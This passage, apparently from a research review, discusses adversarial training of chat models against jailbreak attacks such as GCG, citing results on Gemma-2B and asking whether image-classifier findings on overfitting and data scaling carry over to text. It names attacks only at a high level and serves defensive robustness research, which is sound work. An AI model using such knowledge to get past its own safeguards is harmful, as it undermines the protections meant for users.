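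Few of the detailed findings on image classifiers have been tested directly on text. Xhonneux and colleagues tried single-step training on Gemma-2B. It reduced GCG's success by 62.5 points and MMLU by 2.5, while ten-step training reduced them by 52.5 and 1.4. They did not test the single-step model against stronger perturbations of its embeddings, which would reveal any catastrophic overfitting. Howe and colleagues' classifiers kept becoming more robust with further rounds of training, without the late decline that Rice and colleagues saw in image classifiers, but chat models could still show such a decline.

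The benefit of more data for chat models is still mostly an assumption. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied sets of harmful requests would help, but leave the experiment to later work. The theorems on sample complexity and model size are even harder to apply to chat models, because many assume continuous inputs and perturbations of limited size. The cryptographic hardness results do use strings of discrete symbols, but they depend on a deliberately hidden rule, and there is no evidence that ordinary requests contain one.
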